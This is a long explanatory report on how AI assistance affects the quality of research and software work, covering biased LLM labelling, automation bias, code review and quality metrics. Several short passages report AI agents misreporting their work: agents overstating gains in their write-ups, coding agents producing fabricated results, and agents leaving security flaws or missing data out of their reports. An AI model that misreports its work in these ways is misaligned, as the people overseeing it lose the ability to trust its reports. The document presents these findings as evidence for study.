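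In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 Conservative sentences and 1,000 Labour sentences, and 400 in each set are right-wing. The model has learned to associate right-wing positions with Conservatives, so it applies the label too often to Conservative sentences and too rarely to Labour ones, which creates a false difference between the parties.

| | Conservative | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing sentences | 400 | 400 |
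| Right-wing sentences that the model labels correctly | 380 | 340 |
| Other sentences that it wrongly labels right-wing | 90 | 30 |
| Total labelled right-wing | 470 | 370 |

The model classifies 90% of the sentences correctly, which most researchers would find acceptable. But its results show a gap of 10 percentage points between two parties that do not differ. A standard test would put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in 100,000.

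The gap appears because the errors push in opposite directions. Of the 110 errors in the Conservative sentences, 90 raise the count, while 60 of the 90 errors in the Labour sentences lower it. In general, if *p* is the true share of right-wing sentences, *s* the share of these that the model catches and *f* the share of other sentences that it wrongly includes, then

measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

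If a model catches the same share of relevant cases (*s*) and wrongly includes the same share of irrelevant ones (*f*) for both parties, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). A model that catches 90% and wrongly includes 10% would shrink a real gap of 10 points to 8, so equal error rates tend to hide real differences. When the rates differ between groups, the analysis can also show a difference that doesn't exist.

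Labelling more text makes the false finding look stronger. With 100 sentences per party, the same 10-point gap would not be statistically significant. Cheap labels let researchers use far larger samples, which reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

Part of the 31% comes from the sharp cut-off for statistical significance. Errors were most common near that cut-off, where changing a few labels can change the result, and two careful people labelling the same texts would sometimes reach different results there too. But errors were still frequent when the result was far from the cut-off. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so a model might do worse on a full set of texts. However, the study's models are now old, and larger models did better, although the improvement slowed with size.

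Trying several models and keeping the most sensible-looking result adds to the risk of a false finding. A researcher choosing among the models and instructions in the study could have produced a difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%.

Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, though a sample that small misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they raised the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

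### Agents that run whole projects

When an AI agent carries out a research project from start to finish, the people who assigned it may see only the final report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such agents by the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a way to train AI models that was as good as a recent method developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars.

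GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it to 51.5 and Claude Fable 5's to 50.2. Both agents overstated their gains in their write-ups. Epoch AI found the overstatements because it measured the gains itself, but a company that counted promising reports might have recorded two successes.

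The comparison sets a high standard for the agents because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already proved successful. Most people who try to invent a training method presumably fail too. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

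The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the original authors found a few of their minor results interesting. But the agents drew weak conclusions. To study how to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle, one agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

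An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made almost the same objection. The agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that reviewer on its own.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign, however, that the agents had misrepresented an experiment, and both agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Earlier agents were apparently less reliable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of tasks. Checking for fabrication is not enough, because an agent can report every number honestly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support.

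Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over AI improving itself. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, so they are less likely to be due to one model or its software. But no human team attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors had worked on theirs for months, so the grades show that the papers were poor but don't show that people would have done better in the same time.

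### More ideas than anyone can test

Faster research can also leave more ideas waiting to be tested. If a laboratory used to think of ten ideas a month and test all of them, and now thinks of twenty, its results may improve, because it can test only the ten best. Quality falls if the laboratory tries to test all twenty by testing each one less thoroughly.

The cost of testing varies greatly between fields. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI can propose many new drug molecules, but validating them experimentally is still slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

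Evaluation can fall behind production even when research involves no laboratory work. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to write an empirical paper using Claude, ChatGPT and other tools. The teams generated material faster than they could evaluate it together. Members also worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder for colleagues to follow what they had done. The pilot suggests how a team can finish a paper that no member fully understands, though it cannot show how common this is.

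### Near-perfect answers in physics

The strongest contrary evidence comes from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra had no human hints but could search the web and run programs. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3.

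AI can expose hidden errors in human work as well as add new ones. Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra's answers proved right once the experts had corrected them. Without the disagreement, the errors might well have stayed in the solutions.

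Faulty marking may also have made AI look worse in physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks. The re-grading revealed broken evaluations and showed that the best models were already close to the maximum score.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, fewer than Astra, and three other agents solved between 21 and 34. Some of their mistakes resemble those of a careless analyst and would not have made a program crash. On one problem, two agents applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a question about four dimensions. On another, Opus took its starting data from a related paper although the question specified different data.

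The test also marked only the final answers. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models scored above 95% on 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that did not support it. This may not matter to a physicist who needs one number, but it matters to anyone who wants to extend the argument to a new case, since matching numbers do not establish that a derivation is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026) notes.

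### Does ease of checking explain the contrast?

Each physics problem had one answer that the researchers could check automatically, but judging the two AI papers took experts who had spent months on the same questions. This difference could affect the quality of the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research could lead to quick progress, because developers could use it to train models. An agent can also correct itself more easily when it can test a formula on a few numbers.

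But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation. An agent can measure by experiment how much a new training method improves a model, yet the agents in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human result. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents still could not produce a better paper, apparently because thinking of a stronger design was harder than recognising a weak one.

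The physics problems also differed from the two research tests in that they mostly called for adapting known techniques, and Astra is newer than the models that attempted those tests. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after somebody has found a good question and made it concrete. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard, although they could not quantify this. Giving Astra the broad questions from which physicists derived these calculations would show how much its success depends on that earlier human work.

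To check a model's labels, one person can label a few hundred short texts in a day or two and compare the model's errors between groups. This would expose the false difference between the two parties. But when Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models as labellers, they found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregarded validating the model.

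## Why do authors and reviewers miss faults?

A fault in AI-assisted work usually gets past at least two people. The author decides the AI's draft is good enough to submit, and the reviewer accepts it. Their manager may then see only that the team finished another piece of work. Psychologists studied how people check a machine's work long before AI could write code, and much of their evidence comes from aviation.

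### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking it against other available information. It can lead to omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where someone follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They steered a symbol towards a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across the 100 events, the computer failed to announce an event six times and gave wrong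 advice six times.

| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 it did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the computer did better overall than those without it, but they missed far more of the events it failed to announce. An average can improve while one kind of error becomes much more common. Based on these figures, the computer would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events and students had still relied on it as heavily.

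The students underestimated the computer's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result. They knew it made mistakes but often failed to check the gauges anyway. Aviation Today (2000) describes similar behaviour among professional pilots in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later said that such a warning alone was not enough evidence. Skitka told the magazine that people like to take shortcuts. People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task, and may treat a computer as another member of the team.

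A code reviewer has more time than a pilot, but checking takes more work because the reviewer has no gauge that is always right. The doctors who left serious errors in AI-drafted messages to patients also lacked such a gauge, so they had to know the right answer or look it up.

### Authors misjudge how much AI helps

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's early 2025 test of whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

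That slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both results are also consistent with no change.

The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore left out much of the work where developers expected AI to help most.

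Both trials measured time, not quality. In the first, developers worked on projects with strict reviewers, and their recorded time included any corrections after review. Some of the extra time may have gone into bringing AI drafts up to the usual standard, but the researchers did not compare faults. In the second, some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, which makes even the time comparison harder to interpret.

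The first trial is only weak evidence about missed faults, because someone can misjudge how long a task took and still judge the code well. It is much stronger evidence against relying on developers' own estimates of the time they save. The security experiment by Perry and colleagues is more relevant to missed faults, because people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about it.

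### Authors who do not know their own code

Authors may also miss faults because they no longer understand what they submit. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial, done for Anthropic, of how AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

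The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill people most need for checking AI drafts. Engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. Those without it ran into more errors and probably learned from solving them.

Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic, four engineers who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and better engineers may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after a task with an unfamiliar library, so it does not show that experienced developers become worse at finding faults in code they know well.

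In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

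The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features without the agent. The agent group started this task with better code but lost most of its lead, and did worse than the other group after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or accepted every edit automatically tended to understand the least.

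The questions partly tested memory, because students saw only short extracts of their code, while a developer at work can reread the whole change before submitting it. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, although a better model would not necessarily make its users read more.

When students used the AI agent, those who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as more skilled students did, but understood their own code less well. So reviewers can't assume that someone who submits good-looking code can explain or repair it.

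Most people who program with AI know that its code can be wrong. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 44.5% of practitioners mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code. Of 20 people interviewed, 19 said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before giving it to AI, though one admitted to sometimes submitting code without adequate review.

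People differ more in their ability to check AI-assisted work than in their awareness of its risks. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background, all of whom created software by prompting an AI. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality. But about 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only people with no programming background said they never did.

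### What agents leave out of their reports

Some authors now read the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anyone who works this way depends on the agent to mention whatever went wrong.

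Suppose an agent writing a sales report for the online shop cannot find the refunds file and calculates revenue without it. The report looks complete, and every figure follows from the data the agent used. If the agent mentions the missing file, the author can supply it in a minute. Otherwise the author has to notice that the revenue is too high.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, agents rarely mentioned the security flaws in their code but could often identify them when asked. An author can therefore ask the agent what it could not do and what might be wrong, but this works only for problems the agent can recognise.

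### How much attention do reviewers give each change?

Bodkin and his co-authors also measured human review in GitHub projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Throughout, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI.

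The review rate was usually lower for pull requests with visible signs of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor instead of by pull request. It seems to come mainly from a few very active people whose changes receive little review, rather than from a general habit of approving AI code with little scrutiny. For 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of pull requests, often with automated tools, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. In projects active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

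Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a sign of reduced attention.

Reviewers may still have been writing as many comments as before. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If the amount of reviewed code grew at the same rate, the total number of comments would have stayed level for AI-assisted changes (2.83 × 0.36 ≈ 1.02) and risen by 30% for other changes. Reviewers would then have spread similar or slightly greater effort over nearly three times as much code.

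The drop in both groups also makes it hard to say how much of it AI caused. AI probably also wrote some of the changes that show no visible signs of it. Longer code may need fewer comments per line if much of it is routine, and automated tools may now make the minor comments that people used to write.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found human review recovering in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests by people. However, the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time.

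Agarwal and colleagues find that agents' pull requests are reviewed more often than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less often otherwise. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Counting that developer seems too generous, because someone who misunderstood the task when instructing the agent will probably misunderstand it again when checking the result.

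### How review work shifts from author to reviewer

Two recent surveys help explain why reviewers struggle. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Reviewers who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared their experiences then and now. In each row of the table, the remaining respondents saw no change.

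| What reviewers experienced | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

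Descriptions have improved (last row) even though more authors cannot explain their changes (second row), presumably because AI now writes many of the descriptions. A clear description is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the author understood the change.

Reviewers can also no longer save time by reading less closely when an author has a good record. One interviewee now felt obliged to treat every change as if an intern had written it. Another interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the immediate problem but would have disrupted how nearly all users view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

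These are recollections. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so developers unhappy with review may be overrepresented. Some familiar problems had not grown worse. Reviewers were as likely to say that evidence of testing had improved as that it had deteriorated, and they said authors ignored their comments less often than before.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 77.8% of whom said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers must do when a change arrives without a clear reason, adequate testing or someone responsible for it. If an author saves an hour by not explaining a change, the reviewer may spend more than an hour reconstructing the explanation. The author's count of merged changes is the same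 either way, and the author can use the saved hour to start the next change.

### Do AI reviewers share the blind spots of AI authors?

Many teams use AI to help with the extra reviews. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used it this way. Most of those asked said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. People can report only the misses they know about, so this figure isn't a detection rate.

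Measuring what AI reviewers miss requires code with known faults. The study by Sun and colleagues suggests that a model can often recognise its own mistakes afterwards. The mistakes it still misses are the worrying ones, especially if other models miss them too.

Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 70 of 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 70% of the 30 that the first missed, and 9 get through. If both miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and 30 get through. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Developers in Newman's survey found repeated passes or several agents highly useful for improving AI review, although some interviewees said the agents sometimes found the same problems.

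Agents probably do better on security flaws, which follow known patterns, than on mistakes about what the requester wanted. If nobody has written down that customers may not combine two discount codes, neither the AI author nor the AI reviewer has that information. About a third of developers said AI feedback lacked such unwritten project knowledge at least half the time. To measure how often authors and reviewers miss the same faults, researchers could plant both kinds of fault in real changes and compare what the authoring model, other models and people find. They would also need to include sound changes, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every fault.

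AI reviewers may also make people read less carefully. In the cockpit experiment, students with the computer missed far more of the six events it failed to announce than students without it. A human reviewer could similarly take a lack of AI comments as a sign that the code is sound. Of the developers who answered Newman's question about this, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

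AI review did not seem to solve the shortage of time either. Developers who used it were no more likely than those who didn't to say they could keep up with the volume of changes, and they found keeping up slightly harder. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI when they have too much to review, so this difference doesn't mean AI review made the problem worse.

### What the manager sees

A manager who sees only merged changes learns little about the work of reviewing them. The typical developer in Newman's survey spent six to ten hours a week on code review, which adds nothing to that developer's own count of merged changes. One interviewee said that performance reviews could value merging three pull requests a week more than other work. Another said leaders assumed that AI could finish a task in 40 minutes, without allowing time for review.

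Such a count can make a careful reviewer look unproductive. Suppose one reviewer at the online shop approves ten changes in an afternoon, while another studies four, approves two and sends two back. The first seems five times as productive, even if both returned changes would have exposed customers' orders. The manager would have to know what the second reviewer found to see the value of that work. Only 24% of surveyed developers had used or seen management efforts to measure and prioritise code quality.

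### When do people inspect more closely?

Many reviewers have responded to AI-written code by checking more thoroughly. When Rahman and colleagues asked how review practices had changed, 62.5% of the 200 people who gave a substantive answer described deeper checks, such as running the code themselves or testing unusual cases. One respondent had stopped skimming tests because AI can write many tests that prove very little.

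Respondents also wanted more explanation for AI-written code. If a person had reorganised code without meaning to change what it did, and the automated tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept it without asking for more. Only 19.7% would do the same for AI-written code. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Respondents may also be less strict in practice than they say they would be.

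Reviewers can be this strict only if they are free to refuse work. Many respondents came from open-source projects, where a maintainer can leave a poor submission unread. Of all 239 respondents, 64.9% said they would put off or skip an AI-written change with a vague description, and 51.0% would do so for a very large one that the author had not split up. An employee whose team has a target for merged changes may not have that choice.

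Careful review is more practical when authors prepare their changes for it. The developers in Newman's survey most often chose, as the most helpful measures, having authors review their own changes before submitting them and giving reviewers more information about what a change is for. Nobody has tested whether these measures reduce escaped faults, but both return work to the author, who can do it with the least effort. They help less if the author asks an AI to write the explanation and never reads it.

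A sense of personal responsibility may help too, though it is hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots in simulated flights with airline-style automation were more likely to double-check the automation, and made fewer errors, if they felt accountable for how they worked with it. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Careful pilots may simply feel more responsible, in which case adding a reviewer's name to each change would achieve little.

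Bodkin and his co-authors propose a more demanding form of accountability for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The researchers expect the prospect of an audit would also make staff read more carefully, but no company has tried one yet.

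## Which measures would reveal a decline?

To find out whether AI has made its work better or worse, a team has to compare the useful work it produces with all the labour that goes into it, including checking and repair. One way to express this is

net output per hour = (value of accepted work − rework − expected loss from escaped faults) / (author hours + reviewer hours + repair hours)

A team can count some of these terms but has to estimate others, and researchers have not agreed on how to estimate them. Garousi and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed did not yet use standardised methods to evaluate AI-written code.

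### Filling in the formula

It is better to measure the value of accepted work by weighting each item by its usefulness to whoever asked for it than by counting items, because a count treats a new payment page like a corrected typo. The software blogger Shore, in *Are You Getting Your Money’s Worth from AI?*, points out that doubling the rate of bug fixes is not worth the same as doubling the rate of competitive new features. The requester should set the weights before the work starts, because a polished result might influence weights set afterwards.

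Rework here means the value counted for faulty items and for the changes that undid them. When the online shop merged a faulty discount change, reverted it and merged a corrected version, it counted three items but gained one feature, so rework is two. Repair labour belongs only in the denominator, because subtracting it from the numerator as well would count it twice.

The expected loss is the number of escaped faults, including an estimate of those nobody has found yet, multiplied by the average harm per fault. This term needs the most judgement, because someone has to decide how many useful features would make up for one customer seeing another's address.

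Hours should come from records where possible, since developers are poor at estimating the time AI saves them. Their satisfaction with the tool is no substitute for a measure of hours. In the BNY Mellon survey by Chen and colleagues, 86% of developers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The two answers had a correlation of 0.34, so one accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other.

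In this invented example, one unit of value is an ordinary change.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of accepted work | 100 | 140 |
| Rework | 5 | 14 |
| Escaped faults, found and estimated | 3 | 12 |
| Author hours | 800 | 700 |
| Reviewer hours | 150 | 250 |
| Repair hours | 50 | 150 |

If an escaped fault does as much harm as an ordinary change does good, net output rises from 92 to 104 units per 1,000 hours, a gain of 13%. If it does three times as much harm, net output falls from 86 to 82, a loss of 5%. The gain becomes a loss at about 2.5 units of harm per fault. A team that reports only one figure hides this dependence on the assumed harm, so it should give a range.

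The formula also leaves out the price of the AI. One chief information officer told Shore that his heaviest AI users each spent $21,000 a month on it. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, that equals 210 hours of developer time, more than most people work in a month. The team could add those hours to the formula's denominator.

Later maintenance is harder to include because it may continue for years. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore argues that a team writing code twice as fast must halve the work of maintaining each piece, or its total maintenance work will grow. In a simulation in his other essay, AI doubles both output and maintenance work. The gain disappears after five months, and productivity ends up about 10% lower than it would have been without AI. These results depend on assumptions about maintenance, not data from real teams, but they show why someone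 should keep recording the hours spent on a sample of AI-assisted work for at least a year.

### Faults per change in a fixed window

To calculate a fixed-window fault rate, a team takes all the changes it merged in one month, follows each for the same period, such as 90 days, and divides the number of faults it traces to them by the number of changes. This keeps growth in output from distorting the rate.

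Tracking merged code for only a short time gives a quick answer but can make unfinished work look faulty. In a later study of code survival, Rahman and colleagues found that when Devin changed its own merged code, the median delay was 2.8 days. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next in a series.

The team also has to decide which later changes were repairs. A search for words such as "fix" also picks up changes that only tidied the code's style. Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify 618 commits that people had already labelled. All three agreed on 84% of the commits, and on those they matched the human label 86% of the time. When only two agreed, their label matched 54% of the time. A team could accept the models' label when all three agree and have a person read the rest, about one in six.

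Larger changes get more fixes, so fix counts have to be adjusted for size. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) compares AI-written pull requests that updated the documentation along with the code to those that did not. The ones that updated the documentation had 79% more fixes to the same files within 30 days, but they were also 3.9 times as large, so they had roughly half as many fixes relative to their size.

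Differences between projects can also hide a pattern. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests with and without a later fix looked almost identical when all projects were pooled. Within the same project and for the same number of files, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

The share of changes that need repair within a fixed period is easy to measure if developers record in each repair which change caused the problem. This measure misses faults that nobody notices within that period, including most damage to maintainability.

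### How long does the work last?

Survival analysis measures how long work lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. It has to account for recent work having had less time to fail. Suppose the online shop merged 100 human-written changes twelve months ago and 100 AI-assisted changes three months ago, and has since replaced 40 of the human-written changes and 10 of the AI-assisted ones. If it replaced 10 of the human-written changes in their first three months, the two groups did equally well at the same age, even though the totals make the AI-assisted work look far more durable.

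Survival analysis counts each change as evidence only up to its present age. In this example, 180 of the 200 changes lasted three months. The shop could follow 90 of those for the full year, and 60 of them lasted. The estimated share that lasts a year is

0.90 × 60/90 = 0.60

Counting the 150 changes still in place would have given 75%. The 60% estimate assumes that the newer changes will survive at the same rate as the older ones, but a team that has just adopted AI does not yet know whether they will. It is safer to compare both groups at three months and then wait.

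In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of open-source code from the merge until the end of 2025. Whether Devin's code seemed to last longer than human code depended on how they weighted the code.

| Share of lines changed or deleted | Devin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Every line counts equally | 23.6% | 30.1% |

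A single pull request contributed 41.6% of Devin's lines, so the second row is weak evidence about its typical work. The researchers therefore gave each pull request equal weight in their main analysis. When they compared code within the same projects, Devin's code did not clearly differ from human code over the whole period.

A software team can easily calculate code survival from its version history. But not every changed line was faulty, and bad code can last for years because people are afraid to change it. Survival is therefore more useful as a prompt to investigate than as a measure of quality.

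### Incidents and failed deployments

A severity-weighted incident score gives a serious failure more points than a trivial one. The shop might give a misspelt button 1 point, a wrong charge 20 and a leak of customers' addresses 1,000. These weights are judgements, so managers should set them before they know which team's incidents will be scored.

The worst incidents are also so rare that a change in their rate is hard to detect. A company that averages one serious leak a year has a 37% chance of having none in a given year. If AI doubled the rate, that chance would still be 14%. Counting near misses, such as a leak that a tester found just before release, gives more data.

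The two DORA instability rates measure less severe but more frequent problems. If the shop deploys 50 times in a month and 3 of those deployments need a rollback or an urgent fix, its change fail rate is 6%. If 4 others are unplanned repairs after incidents, its deployment rework rate is 8%.

DORA has revised its definitions over the years, so old and new figures may not be comparable. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that in 2023 DORA stopped counting failures with outside causes, such as a data centre outage, when measuring how fast teams recover.

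Both rates depend on how many changes a team puts into each deployment. If 1% of changes cause a failure, a deployment with 5 changes fails about 4.9% of the time and one with 10 fails about 9.6%. A team that uses AI to write twice as many changes but deploys as often as before would see its change fail rate nearly double, even if its code was just as good. Recording the number of changes in each deployment would reveal the increase in deployment size.

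Harvey recommends applying the DORA metrics to one application at a time, because a mobile app and a mainframe system have little in common. Many teams already have the data. But the two rates cover only urgent problems, so a wrong tax calculation that nobody notices until the annual audit would affect neither.

### Review depth and comprehension audits

Review depth measures the effort that goes into checking, for example by the share of changes reviewed or the number of comments per thousand lines. Bodkin and colleagues counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, which kept a few long discussions from dominating the result. They suggest that AI companies could also use logs of conversations with agents to measure how long staff spend inspecting the output and how often they question it.

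Code review figures, such as the number of comments, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A careful reviewer may read for an hour and find nothing worth a comment. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received shorter reviews with fewer comments, but the differences were tiny. The time between opening and merging a pull request is an even weaker guide to reviewers' attention where merging is automatic. Most of the AI-written pull requests in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* merged within minutes.

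Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test directly how well staff understand their work. Each audit would be a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, held at short notice, in which staff could use AI only to find and display the work. At least one of them would have to be able to explain each important part of the work's design, behaviour and development. They would only need to be familiar with the results, and nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The grade would depend on what they understood when they approved the work, so last-minute study should not help.

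If a share *p* of all work would fail such an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the work was poorly understood. However, 17 audits can't show whether a low failure rate is rising, because they would find at least one failure 58% of the time at a failure rate of 5% and 76% of the time at 8%.

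Seventeen meetings with two auditors and three members of staff would take about 128 hours, plus preparation. A team would learn whether its people could repair the work in an emergency, but not whether the work is correct, because someone can clearly explain a mistaken design. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies that develop advanced AI, and think extending them to ordinary software is promising.

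### Adjusting output for size

A team can correct a count of pull requests by estimating how much work each one contains. Epoch AI did this for 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three AI models read a summary and sample of each merged change and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each person on each day.

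In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these working days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure comes from only 101 days, but the share was about 1% in both of the next two quarters, so the rise looks real.

The models agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with correlations of at least 0.95, but not on the number of hours. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method is therefore better for comparing months than for judging whether a change took 10 hours or 25. Epoch AI also calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

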